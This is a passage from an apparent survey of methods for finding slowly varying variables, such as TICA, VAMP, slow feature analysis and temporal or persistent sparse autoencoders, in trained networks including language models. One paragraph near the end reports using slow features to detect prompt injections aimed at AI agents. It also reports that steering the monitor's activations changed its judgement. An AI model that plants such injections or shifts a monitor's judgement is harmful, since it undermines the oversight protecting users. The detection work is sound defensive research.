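|---|---|---|
| TICA, without averaging | 0 | Nothing persists as a decaying mode |
| Slow feature analysis | 0.5 | The sum of the two numbers |
| VAMP | 1 | The current number predicts the later copy |

Attention can easily create such copies in a transformer, so a perfect VAMP correlation at a lag of one token might mean only that the network stores the previous token. All correlations in the example vanish at a lag of two, so testing several lags would reveal the problem.

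*Deeptime* (Hoffmann, Scherer and colleagues, 2021) describes a software library that includes most of these methods, and it states the general trade-off between VAMP and TICA. VAMP applies to more systems, but its values usually don't correspond to timescales. TICA needs less data if its assumptions hold, and it often works reasonably well when they don't. Running both on activations seems wise, since a large disagreement would indicate that the dynamics are strongly irreversible.

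### Sources with equal timescales

Even with unlimited data, these methods can only separate signals that differ in speed. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent signals of variance 1, and both have correlation λ after the chosen lag. Any rotated combination,

y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ

also has variance 1, and its correlation is λ cos²θ + λ sin²θ = λ. Every rotation is therefore equally slow. The methods can find the plane that contains s₁ and s₂, but they return arbitrary directions within it. If a document's topic and tone persisted for equally long, TICA could return two directions that each mixed topic with tone.

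Nearly equal timescales cause almost as much trouble. Suppose the true correlations are 0.95 and 0.94, and sampling error adds a spurious lagged covariance e between the two whitened signals. This error rotates the estimated directions by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2e/(0.95 − 0.94). If e is 0.005, the rotation is 22.5 degrees. If the second correlation were 0.1 instead, the same error would rotate the directions by about a third of a degree.

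Using several lags can help, because two signals with the same correlation at one lag may differ at another. If their correlations match at every lag, the analyst needs information other than speed. *Estimating Driving Forces of Nonstationary Time Series with Slow Feature Analysis* suggests independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose outputs are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated. This can work if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian. With two independent Gaussian signals of equal variance, any rotation of them is also independent, so ICA can't tell the rotations apart either.

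All this assumes that the measurements are linear mixtures of the sources. With nonlinear mixtures, independence alone is not enough to recover the sources, even with unlimited data. For example, we can treat two independent standard Gaussian variables as coordinates in a plane and rotate each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. The new coordinates are also independent standard Gaussians, even though each is a nonlinear mixture of the old ones.

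Time order can remove much of this freedom. Distorting or mixing signals usually makes them vary faster, so the slowest function an analyst can find is likely to be an undistorted source. Escalante-B. and Wiskott describe an extension of slow feature analysis that finds the slowest source, removes it from the data and repeats. In tests on nonlinear mixtures of two sounds, the correlation between true and estimated sources exceeded 0.9 in about 93% of cases.

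*Time Series Source Separation with Slow Flows* (2020) trains an invertible neural network to turn a time series into slow components. Based on identifiability theorems, which state when data determine the hidden sources, it concludes that these components match the true sources up to a linear mixing, which linear ICA must then undo. This remaining ambiguity is similar to the rotations of equally slow signals.

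Features in a language model probably don't satisfy the conditions for that last step. Topic and tone, for example, aren't independent, since obituaries are usually somber. Linear ICA also can't find more sources than there are measurements, whereas the sparse autoencoders described earlier use about 16,000 directions for a vector of 2,304 numbers. It would therefore be safer to treat a group of equally slow directions as one subspace and intervene on all of it together.

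## Trained networks whose true variables are known

The methods in the previous section return slow directions for almost any set of activations, so finding one doesn't show that networks learn to keep slow variables. When researchers know which variables generated the data, they can test that claim by comparing how long each variable persists with how well the trained network represents it.

### A running total in sentiment networks

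An early favourable result came from recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a single vector called the hidden state by h(t) = F(h(t − 1), x(t)), where x(t) represents the current token. Because F is the same at every step, a recurrent network resembles a physical system more closely than a transformer's stack of layers does, although it also receives a new input at each step.

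Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained four types of recurrent network to label reviews as positive or negative. They analysed the networks with a method that David Sussillo and Omri Barak published in 2013, which searches for hidden states that barely change when the network receives no input. Starting from states that the network visits while reading, the method adjusts h to minimise

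q = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of entries in h. The researchers counted a state as an approximate fixed point if q was below 10⁻⁸.

They found about 500 such points for each type of network, and the points lay along a curve. A state pushed off the curve soon returned to it, but a state pushed along the curve stayed near its new position, which makes the curve a line attractor. Words such as "amazing" moved the state towards one end, words such as "horrible" moved it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. The position along the curve was therefore a running total of the evidence. The curve was also aligned with the weights that produce the network's answer, so movement along it changes that answer.

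Near each fixed point, the researchers approximated F with a matrix whose eigenvalues give the decay time of each mode. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode had a decay time of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had decay times of about 100. The average review had about 175 words. After 175 tokens, a mode with a decay time of 1,000 retains 84% of what a word contributed, while one with a decay time of 100 retains 17%. Researchers later found similar structures in networks that sort texts into more than two classes. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), with N classes the line becomes a simplex (the generalisation of a triangle) with N − 1 dimensions.

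This is good evidence that networks can build slow variables, but the training task practically required them to. The networks had to give a single answer at the end of each review, so they had to remember evidence from the beginning, which next-token prediction doesn't require.

A running total also ignores word order. On Yelp reviews, the best recurrent network was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 93.4% for a model that only counts words, so the networks probably used more than a running total. On IMDB film reviews, however, the word-counting model did better than all four networks. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined this in an artificial task, where "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. The trained network had a line attractor, along with short-lived modes for the effects of "not" and "extremely"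 that an analyst who kept only the slowest mode would have missed.

### Models that predict their own representations

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) comes closer to learning slow variables from prediction alone. An encoder turns each frame of a video into a vector, and a predictor uses it to forecast the next frame's vector. The vector doesn't need to hold enough information to redraw the frame.

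As with VAMPnets, training has to stop the encoder from giving every input the same output. VICReg does this by pushing each entry of the output vector to vary between videos and different entries to be uncorrelated. SimCLR pushes the vectors of different videos apart. VICReg's constraints are nearly the same as those in slow feature analysis, which suggests that the model may learn similar variables.

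In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), Vlad Sobal and colleagues tested this with 17-frame videos of a dot moving around a square. The predictor received each movement of the dot as input. A linear probe could locate the dot from the model's vectors when the background noise changed in every frame, but not when the noise stayed the same throughout each video.

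The failure occurs because the encoder can score perfectly without any information about the dot. If it copies only values from the fixed noise into its vector, the prediction error is zero, because the noise never changes within a video. The values also differ between videos and are independent of one another, so they satisfy VICReg's other requirements.

A second experiment used three dots in separate colour channels. One stayed still within each video, one made movements that the predictor received as inputs, and one made movements that it didn't receive. The table gives the probe's typical error in locating each dot, in a square with sides of length 1:

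| Training method | Stationary dot | Controlled dot | Random dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.066 | 0.277 | 0.273 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.025 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Reconstructing the frames | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.182 |
| Training directly on the positions | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |
| No training (random weights) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.278 |

The JEPA models located the stationary dot well and the other two badly. Errors on the random dot are expected, since its path was unpredictable. But the controlled dot's next position follows exactly from its current position and its movement, so it is as predictable as the stationary one. With VICReg, the error for the controlled dot was larger than with random weights. It seems unlikely that the encoder lacked room for two more coordinates, since the vectors had 512 entries.

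A preference for slow variables can therefore harm a predictor's representation. This preference depends on the training objective, since a model trained to reconstruct the frames located both predictable dots. A language model is more like the reconstruction model here, because it is trained to predict actual tokens, which can't be replaced with an easier target. The JEPA results are direct evidence of a slow bias in one family of models but only weak evidence about language models.

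### Why a model might keep an unpredictable variable

Slowness doesn't fully explain which variables a JEPA keeps, because a variable with an unpredictable future can still help predict other variables. For example, if a traffic light changes at random, its current colour doesn't help predict its next colour, but it does help predict whether a waiting cyclist will move.

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, therefore consider sets of variables instead of judging each one separately. Let Y(S) be the values of a set S of variables. They prove that an ideally trained JEPA chooses the set that maximises

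I(Y_t(S); Y_{t+1}(S))

among the sets that exactly fill its capacity. Training fixes the distribution of the vectors, and hence their entropy. The only way to reduce prediction error is then to make the next vector less uncertain given the current one, which increases the mutual information between them. The proof assumes that prediction errors are Gaussian and equally large in every direction.

The chosen set also minimises the sum of two quantities. The first is the uncertainty about the set's next values that remains even when the entire current frame is known. The second is the information in the current frame that would help predict those values but is missing from the set. Including a random traffic light in the set increases the first quantity and can reduce the second.

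To test this, the researchers made videos containing two photographs and a small coloured light. Each step replaced one photograph and kept the other. With probability q, the current light determined which photograph to replace, and otherwise the choice was random. A fair coin flip always determined the next light.

Storing the light always takes one bit. To someone who already knows the photographs, the light provides 1 − H(p) bits about the next frame, where p = (1 + q)/2 is the probability that it correctly indicates which photograph will change, and H(p) is the entropy of a coin with that bias. This is zero at q = 0, about 0.19 bits at q = 0.5 and one bit at q = 1. As the theory predicts, a probe read the light from the model's three-number vector more accurately as q increased.

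This is a counterexample to the idea that predictors keep only slow variables. The light's current colour is uncorrelated with its next colour, so a search for persistent variables would give it an eigenvalue of zero. The colour helps predict the next frame only in combination with the current photographs. VAMP also finds variables that predict something other than themselves, but it could detect this effect only through functions that combine the colour and the photographs.

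Whether a model keeps a slow variable can also depend on unrelated parts of the data. In another experiment, Levy and colleagues used two pairs of photographs, with frequent copying within each pair but no connection between the pairs. When they made copying more reliable in one pair, the model represented that pair better and the other pair worse, even though the other pair had not changed. A slow variable can therefore disappear from a model because a competing variable became more predictable. When they enlarged one group from 2 photographs to 16 without changing the average copying rate, the model represented that group's photographs less well, apparently because the whole group no longer fit in the model.

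The theory explains the fixed-noise result, because fixed noise adds no uncertainty however much of it the model stores. It also explains why the preference for slow variables depends on the time step. Levy and colleagues mention an experiment by Markus Karmann and colleagues, in which a JEPA trained on the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score but suppressed the fast-moving ball. With a shorter time step, the ball would move less in each step, and the model might encode it too.

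The theory explains the three dots less well. Like the stationary dot, the controlled dot adds no uncertainty once its movement is known. Ignoring it is therefore consistent with the theory, but the theory doesn't explain why a model would prefer the stationary one. Perhaps "stays the same" is an easier rule to learn than "add the movement to the position."

### Beliefs about a hidden state

The light experiment used vectors of only three numbers as both the input and the prediction target. Experiments with small transformers are closer to language modelling because the target is the next token. Researchers can generate the tokens with a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state moves at random among a few values and emits a token at each step. The best possible prediction depends on the belief state, the list of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to each value of the hidden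 state after reading the tokens so far.

If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and the next token is x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT(x) / [sum of the entries of ηT(x)]

where T(x) contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x. This is Bayes' rule.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, first used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9. Each state also has its own token, which appears 85% of the time when the process enters or remains in that state. The formula gives the following beliefs:

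| Tokens so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A | 85% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, A | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| A, A, B | 54% | 42% | 4% |

The hidden state lasts ten tokens on average, but a single unexpected token can reduce the belief in state 1 from 97% to 54%. The possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle with one corner for each state.

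The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on these tokens and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to only 20% of the inputs also worked on held-out data. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the regression alone probably did not create the shape. The match improved during training.

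A belief can change at every token and still be slow on average. Averaged over the possible next tokens, the new belief is ηT, where T is the sum of the T(x) matrices. For Mess3, this multiplies the belief's distance from one third by 0.85 at each step. In a long sequence, the belief therefore has a lag-one correlation of 0.85 and a timescale of about six tokens, while the tokens have a lag-one correlation of 0.51. TICA should rank the belief above the current token, so Mess3 fits the slow-variable account fairly well.

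The second process in the study repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. Each random bit helps predict at most the next two tokens, and no two tokens are correlated. An observer who doesn't know where each group of three begins can have any of 36 beliefs about the process's state. The transformer represented these beliefs, although the researchers had to combine activations from all layers to recover them.

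Many of these 36 beliefs give the same next-token prediction and differ only in their predictions for later tokens. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The transformer therefore kept information that was useful only for later tokens, which supports the claim that next-token training rewards some memory. But the useful memory was short, and a method that kept only long-lasting variables would have found at most the position in the three-token cycle.

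Persistence plays no part in the theory behind these results. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes the belief as a vector that determines the probabilities of all possible futures, so texts with nearby vectors must lead to similar predictions. An ideal predictor has to distinguish two texts whenever their futures differ, whether the difference lasts for a thousand tokens or one. Shai and colleagues note that a hand-built transformer solves the three-bit problem perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear map is not required for ideal prediction, but training happened to produce it.

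Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results meet only the first condition for tracking. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) describes a suitable test. The test groups activations into states, replaces one activation with the average for a chosen state, and compares the output with the exact prediction for that state. It also swaps activations between texts in the same state and in different states. Even so, the paper treats as unsupported the idea that the transformer's whole computation is a simple Markov process.

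### Planetary orbits

Orbits can serve as a test because their conserved variables are known exactly. A planet's position, its velocity and the gravitational force on it change continually, while its mass and the size, shape and orientation of its elliptical orbit stay constant if no other planet disturbs it.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the next positions had an R² above 0.9999. To test whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics, they trained it further on a few examples of a new quantity and examined how it generalised. They reasoned that a model that already represents the Newtonian state should extend simple functions of that state correctly.

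The model did badly. After it was trained further on the size of the gravitational force, a search for the formula that best matched its answers gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities. The results were much the same in experiments with two bodies of similar mass and in a version of the test that made constants such as mass easier to infer.

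A model doesn't necessarily track a quantity just because it is conserved. A planet's mass is conserved, but in the main simulations the planets were far lighter than their star and exerted no force on one another, so mass had almost no effect on a planet's path. Inferring it would therefore barely help a model that only has to predict positions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues trained transformers directly on the coordinates of single planets and varied the number of past positions available. They then used linear probes to look for two sets of variables:

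| Past positions available | R² for the changing force | R² for the constants of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long context, the model represented the conserved quantities almost perfectly, as the slow-variable account predicts, but with a short context it represented the fast-changing force better. The last two positions are enough for Newton's equations, but the longer context also made predictions more accurate because the model could average out noise over many points. Whether a predictor represents conserved quantities better than fast-changing ones can thus depend on the length of its context. However, the models differed only in how precisely they represented these variables, since an R² of 0.9 means both kinds were largely readable in both models. The experiments also didn't test which of these variables the models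 used.

Another reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), argues that further training can damage the representation it is supposed to measure. For Jupiter, the forces a model predicted after such training had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true forces, as if gravity pushed the planet away. A probe that left the network unchanged gave correlations above 0.85 on planets where further training failed, although it had problems with Venus and Uranus. This suggests that the network contained more physics than Vafa and colleagues found. It doesn't refute their narrower finding that the network failed to use that physics when it learned something new.

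Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest another way that a predictor can lose information. After further training to reconstruct the board, models often produced boards that were wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. The models seemed to merge positions that allow the same next moves, even though those positions can lead to different games later. The three-bit transformer kept such states apart. Othello has far more than 36 states, so limited capacity may explain the difference.

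### Finding a pendulum's energy without labels

All the experiments so far looked for variables that the researchers already had in mind. A stricter test is whether a search for conserved quantities can find the right variable without labels. Some networks are designed to make this easy. *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (2026) used an architecture built around conserved quantities, and the learned variables typically deviated from constant values by only 2–12% of the observed motion.

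Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, tried the search on DreamerV3, a general-purpose video-prediction model with no built-in conservation laws. Bao trained three copies on videos of a frictionless pendulum and looked for the function C of the model's internal state that minimised

(average variance of C within a video) / (variance of C over all videos)

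This ratio is 0 for a conserved quantity and close to 1 for a function that varies as much within a video as between videos. The candidates were polynomials up to fourth order in twelve directions of the internal state. Because any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved, a second criterion, based on the equations of mechanics, helped choose among the leading candidates.

The resulting function had a correlation of 0.967 to 0.975 with the pendulum's true energy in the three copies. This is not conclusive, because the same search on six untrained networks gave correlations between 0.17 and 0.91. A network with random weights can preserve enough information about the pendulum's position and speed for a flexible search to reconstruct the energy. Energy is also essentially the only quantity in this simple system that stays constant within a video and differs between videos, so a successful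 search will probably find it.

A better control was to train the same model on a pendulum with friction, which gradually loses energy, so the search should find no conserved quantity. It found none. The best ratio on held-out data was at least 0.98, compared with at most 0.012 for the frictionless pendulum.

Bao also intervened on the model's internal state. When the model predicted 50 frames without seeing new ones, its version of the energy drifted. Nudging the state back towards the original energy at each step reduced the prediction error by about 3% in all three copies. Similar corrections based on random polynomials usually made predictions worse, with a median increase in error of 54%. But in one copy, 3 of the 20 random corrections worked better than the energy correction, so the evidence that the model specifically uses this quantity is strong for only the other two.

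## Features that persist across a text

The true variables behind ordinary text are unknown, so researchers can't check a language model's features against them, as they could with a pendulum. They have to find the features and measure their persistence at the same time. Since 2025, several groups have tried to do this by redesigning the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Their results mostly fit a division between slow features that follow the topic and fast features that respond to particular words. However, some of the slowness comes from the redesigned SAEs rather than the language model.

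### Why an ordinary SAE hides persistence

An ordinary SAE learns by minimising a sum over tokens,

Σₜ ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖²

where xₜ is the activation at token t, D is the dictionary, and zₜ lists how strongly each feature is active, with only a few non-zero entries. Shuffling the tokens leaves this sum unchanged, and many SAEs do train on shuffled tokens. An SAE can still represent the topic, because the network has already mixed earlier context into xₜ. But it gains nothing by representing the topic in the same way at neighbouring tokens.

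The limit on active features adds to the problem. If an SAE can use about 20 features per token, a topic feature takes up one of those places at every token. Combining topic and part of speech in a single feature, such as "noun in a biology text", would save a place, but that feature would switch off at the next verb. A property that lasts for pages can therefore appear as a series of brief features.

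*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a hidden assumption in this method. Minimising the sum, with a penalty for active features, is equivalent to finding the most probable features if each token's features are assumed to be independent of every other token's. This assumption also implies that the typical number of active features stays the same throughout a text. In the two language models studied, the activations occupied more dimensions as the text went on, and up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, since 500 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would capture about 22% of the variance.

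Luo and colleagues showed that the features of ordinary SAEs do persist, even though nothing in the training encourages it. They used Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they measured p, the extent of the activation along the feature's direction, at tokens where the feature was active and again τ tokens later:

R(τ) = [average p, τ tokens after the feature is active − overall average p] / [average p when the feature is active − overall average p]

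R is 1 if the signal remains at full strength and 0 if it has returned to its usual level. The control texts combined sentences from different documents, so each sentence made sense but the text as a whole did not.

In real documents, R fell roughly as τ^(−0.32) and stayed clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest lag tested. In the shuffled control, the exponent was about −0.9. If both curves followed these power laws from a lag of one token, about 23% of the signal would remain after 100 tokens in a real document, compared with under 2% in the control. The persistence therefore depends on the continuity of the document. Showing that training produced it would require the same measurement on an untrained network.

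Knowing which features were active earlier did little to help reconstruct later activations. It removed at most 0.89% of the SAE's remaining error at a lag of one token, and about 0.02% at a lag of 16 in Gemma, probably because the network has already copied most of the useful context into the current activation.

### Making neighbouring tokens agree

In their Temporal SAEs, Bhalla and colleagues reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level features, which they expect to change slowly, and 80% for low-level ones. They train the high-level features to reconstruct the activation as well as possible on their own and to be similar at adjacent tokens, and they train the full dictionary to reconstruct the activation better than the high-level features alone.

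The third part is a contrastive term. For token i in a batch, it is

−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ]

where s(i, j) measures the similarity between the high-level features of token i and those of the token just before token j. This is small when token i resembles its own predecessor more than it resembles the predecessors of tokens from other texts. The comparison rules out constant features, as the unit-variance rule does in slow feature analysis.

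The contrastive term favours anything that neighbouring tokens share and other texts lack, including language and formatting, whether or not it relates to meaning. In one test, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random token from up to about 25 tokens earlier, instead of with its immediate predecessor. With probes limited to five features, accuracy at identifying which exam question a token came from rose by 0.11, while accuracy fell by 0.02 for the question's subject and by 0.10 for parts of speech. The longer lag therefore favoured whatever distinguished one question from another, which was not necessarily its subject.

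With the standard settings, Temporal SAEs revealed a text's subject better than ordinary SAEs and were nearly as good at revealing parts of speech. Bhalla and colleagues also intervened on 30 features while the model generated text. Strengthening a high-level temporal feature changed the text's meaning and kept it more coherent than interventions with ordinary SAEs did. Strong interventions with ordinary SAEs often made the model repeat a single token. A language model graded the outputs, with some manual checks, so this is moderately good evidence that the slower directions affect the network's output.

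When the researchers joined unrelated texts, some features from an earlier text stayed active in later ones. A Temporal SAE's encoder uses only the current activation, so the signal from the earlier text must have been in the network's activations.

### Separating the predictable from the new

Temporal Feature Analysis, which Lubana and colleagues propose, doesn't require any individual feature to be slow. It splits each activation into two parts:

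xₜ ≈ Dpₜ + Dnₜ

An attention layer calculates the predictable part, pₜ, by combining information from earlier tokens. A standard SAE then encodes what remains as the novel part, nₜ, which must be sparse. The training objective is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features in the novel part only. (The conference version of *Priors in time* calls this method a "Temporal SAE" too, although it differs from Bhalla and colleagues' method.)

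The predictable part is not a pure forecast, because the attention layer uses the current activation to choose which earlier tokens to draw on. It need not be slow either, since a regularly repeating pattern is also predictable. To see what it contained in practice, Lubana and colleagues split the activations of Gemma-2-2B into slowly and quickly varying halves with equal energy. They then measured how similar each half was to the features that different methods found, on a scale from 0 to 1:

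| Features | Similarity to the slow half | Similarity to the fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The predictable part mostly changed slowly, and ordinary SAEs were closer to the novel part, which changed quickly. In 50 artificial stories with clear boundaries between events, the predictable part was also much more similar between two tokens in the same event than between two in different events. The novel part showed no such contrast, and ordinary SAEs showed little.

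However, the predictable part may contain less information than its size suggests. On web text, it made up about 80% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 17% of the variance, while the novel part explained 66%. A large offset that was the same in every text would have this effect, because it would be perfectly predictable but contain no information about the current text. Lubana and colleagues subtracted the average before comparing events, so such an offset can't explain the result of that comparison.

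They also acknowledge that their method replaces one assumption with another. It treats the novel part as independent from token to token, which may not be true.

### Learning a timescale for each feature

Both of these designs decide in advance which part of the representation should carry context. Luo and colleagues wanted to learn this from the data. In their Persistent SAE, the encoder first produces a sparse activation aₜ for each feature, as usual. Each feature then has a state hₜ that combines this activation with the previous state:

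hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

The decoder reconstructs the network's activation from the states of all the features. Training adjusts a separate λ for each feature, between 0 and 0.999, solely to make the reconstruction accurate. A feature's state is the current activation if λ is 0, and otherwise a running average with a memory of about −1/ln λ tokens.

For Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.13, which corresponds to a memory of half a token, and 95% of features had a λ below about 0.45. The final median was between 0.134 and 0.142 whether every λ started at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Increasing the length of the training texts from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median only from 0.122 to 0.151.

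The slow features also had shorter memories than their name suggests. Among the examples that Luo and colleagues list for Gemma, a feature for cosmology has a λ of 0.918, or a memory of about 12 tokens, and one for personal growth has a λ of 0.770, or about 4 tokens. With a λ of 0.918, only about 1% of an activation remains in the state after 50 tokens, so such a feature can follow a subject for longer than that only if the network keeps reactivating it.

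Larger models tended to have slower features. The median λ rose from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B, a model about 75 times as large. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may track context over longer distances, but they haven't tested this.

A feature's λ carries information about persistence. When the researchers sorted features into five groups by λ, the groups with higher λ also had higher R(τ) in both models. But λ is not a direct measure of how long a property lasts. If the current activation shows the topic clearly at every token, the encoder can detect it afresh each time and has little need for memory. Memory helps when the topic is visible only at some tokens, or when it leaves room for other features under the limit of 20 active features. That limit applies to a but not to the states, which held about 475 non-zero entries per token in Pythia and 560 in Gemma.

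### What the slow features contain

Luo and colleagues use "slow" for the 1% of features with the highest λ and "fast" for the half with the lowest. Their examples of slow features include cosmology, ethnic conflict and alpine ecology. The fast examples include the word "In" at the start of a sentence, the phrase "U.S. Pat. No." and a database command for creating a table. These are hand-picked features with good explanations, so they illustrate the division between topics and words but don't show how many features fit it.

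A test with exam questions measured part of it. The researchers joined segments on different subjects and trained linear probes to identify the subject at each token. In the table, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All results are for Gemma-2-2B, where 1% of the dictionary is 164 features:

| Features given to the probe | Variance explained by the SAE | Score with 1% of features | Score with all features |
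|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random order | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary SAE with a running average added, λ = 0.9, random order | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary SAE with λ fitted afterwards, slowest first | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE, random order | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's features contained nearly all the information about the subject that the probe could get from the whole dictionary. Choosing features by λ worked almost as well as choosing them using the subject labels. This is the best evidence so far that an analyst can find topic-like features by looking for slow ones.

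The highest score in the table, 0.91, came from a much simpler method, a running average of every feature in an ordinary SAE, but this made the reconstruction far worse. The Persistent SAE's advantage is that it concentrates information about the subject in a few features while still reconstructing well. Joint training also matters. In the third row, the researchers kept an ordinary SAE's encoder fixed and learned only a λ for each feature, and the slowest features carried little information about the subject.

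Because the probe in this test had access to the states, which are averages over earlier tokens, its success doesn't show that the network represents the subject in each activation. Slow feature analysis avoids this ambiguity by computing each output from a single moment's measurement. In one text that joined four subjects, the average similarity between the slow features' states was 0.57 higher for pairs of tokens on the same subject than for pairs on different subjects. For the same features' activations a, before averaging, the difference was only 0.03.

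Information about a text's subject also seems to be spread over groups of features. For each feature, Luo and colleagues identified the eight others most often active nearby. These partners were more active when a new document continued the previous subject than when the subject changed, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. The difference was smaller for the feature itself. This supports the earlier suggestion to treat several slow directions as one subspace.

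Slow features were harder to explain than fast ones. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict where the feature would be active. On Pythia, the average score was 0.93 for fast features and 0.84 for slow ones, and on Gemma, 0.89 and 0.79. The test may be unfair to slow features because it used the activations a rather than the states. Slow features were active more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, so a description such as "cosmology" may be correct but bad at predicting the exact tokens.

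Luo and colleagues also tested whether slow features could help detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. Gemma-2-2B acted as an external monitor, and its slow features retained a clearer signal of the injection than its other features did, up to 350 tokens after it. Pushing the monitor's activations along a direction built from those slow features changed its judgement more than the alternatives did. The experiment did not change the actions of the agent, which was a different model.

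### Averaging over a whole turn

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the activations over one turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the model, and trains a standard SAE on these averages instead of on individual tokens. For an average x̄, the objective is ‖x̄ − Dz‖², again with few non-zero entries in z.

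Averaging keeps slow signals and suppresses fast ones, as in the three random sequences used to illustrate the information bottleneck. Over a turn of 100 tokens, the average retains about 74% of the variance of the sequence with a correlation of 0.99 per step and about 3% for the one with a correlation of 0.5. It erases almost all of the alternating sequence, even though that sequence is as predictable as the slow one.

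The researchers recorded the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, as it processed a large dataset of conversations between people and chatbots, and trained their SAEs on these activations. In one example, a chatbot wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles. The main features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic but did not reflect the error.

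In a larger test, another language model compared lists of feature descriptions with a detailed summary of each turn. It judged the turn-averaged list more complete in 87.9% of comparisons. But when it used a list to pick the right turn from ten candidates, it succeeded only 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged list. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with the best list from an ordinary SAE, because rare words identify a text well.

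Turn-averaged features are not necessarily slow within a turn. A feature with strength 10 at every tenth token and 0 elsewhere has the same average as one with strength 1 throughout. Der and colleagues consider this an advantage over Temporal SAEs, because in their experience concept features often appear at scattered positions and don't vary smoothly. Luo and colleagues' result on punctuation also supports this view. If a network updates its record of the topic mainly at the ends of clauses, a method that compares adjacent tokens could miss a topic that lasts for pages.

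### How much of the slowness is imposed

All four designs build in some smoothness, and they differ in what they assume and how much reconstruction they give up. The table gives the share of variance that each method explained, or the error where that is the only measure:

| Design | What it assumes in advance | Reconstruction, compared with an ordinary SAE | What makes the result smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
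| Temporal SAE | A fixed 20% of features should match at adjacent tokens | 0.75, compared with 0.76 | The contrastive term |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | One part should come from earlier tokens | 0.79, compared with 0.79 | Attention over earlier tokens |
| Persistent SAE | Each feature's state should decay exponentially, at a learned rate | 0.73, compared with 0.73 | A running average |
| Turn-averaged SAE | Only the average over a turn matters | Error of 1.799 per token, compared with 0.162 | One average for the whole turn |

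The first three rows are for Gemma-2-2B, with web text in the second row. On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE has an error above 1, which is worse than outputting all zeros. On averages, which it was built to reconstruct, its error is 0.097, compared with 0.355 for an ordinary SAE. Der and colleagues also trained a nested version, in which one group of features reconstructs the average and the whole dictionary reconstructs the tokens. Its errors were 0.116 for averages and 0.167 for tokens, so a single SAE can do both with little added error.

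The Persistent SAE assumes the least about which features are slow, but its states are smooth partly because its formula averages activations. Luo and colleagues measured smoothness by the largest jump in a feature between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the network's activation, so a lower score is smoother. On Gemma, the slow features' states scored 0.03, but their activations before averaging scored 0.26, rougher than an ordinary SAE's 0.14. The order of the timescales is more likely to reflect the data, because training could have set every λ close to zero.

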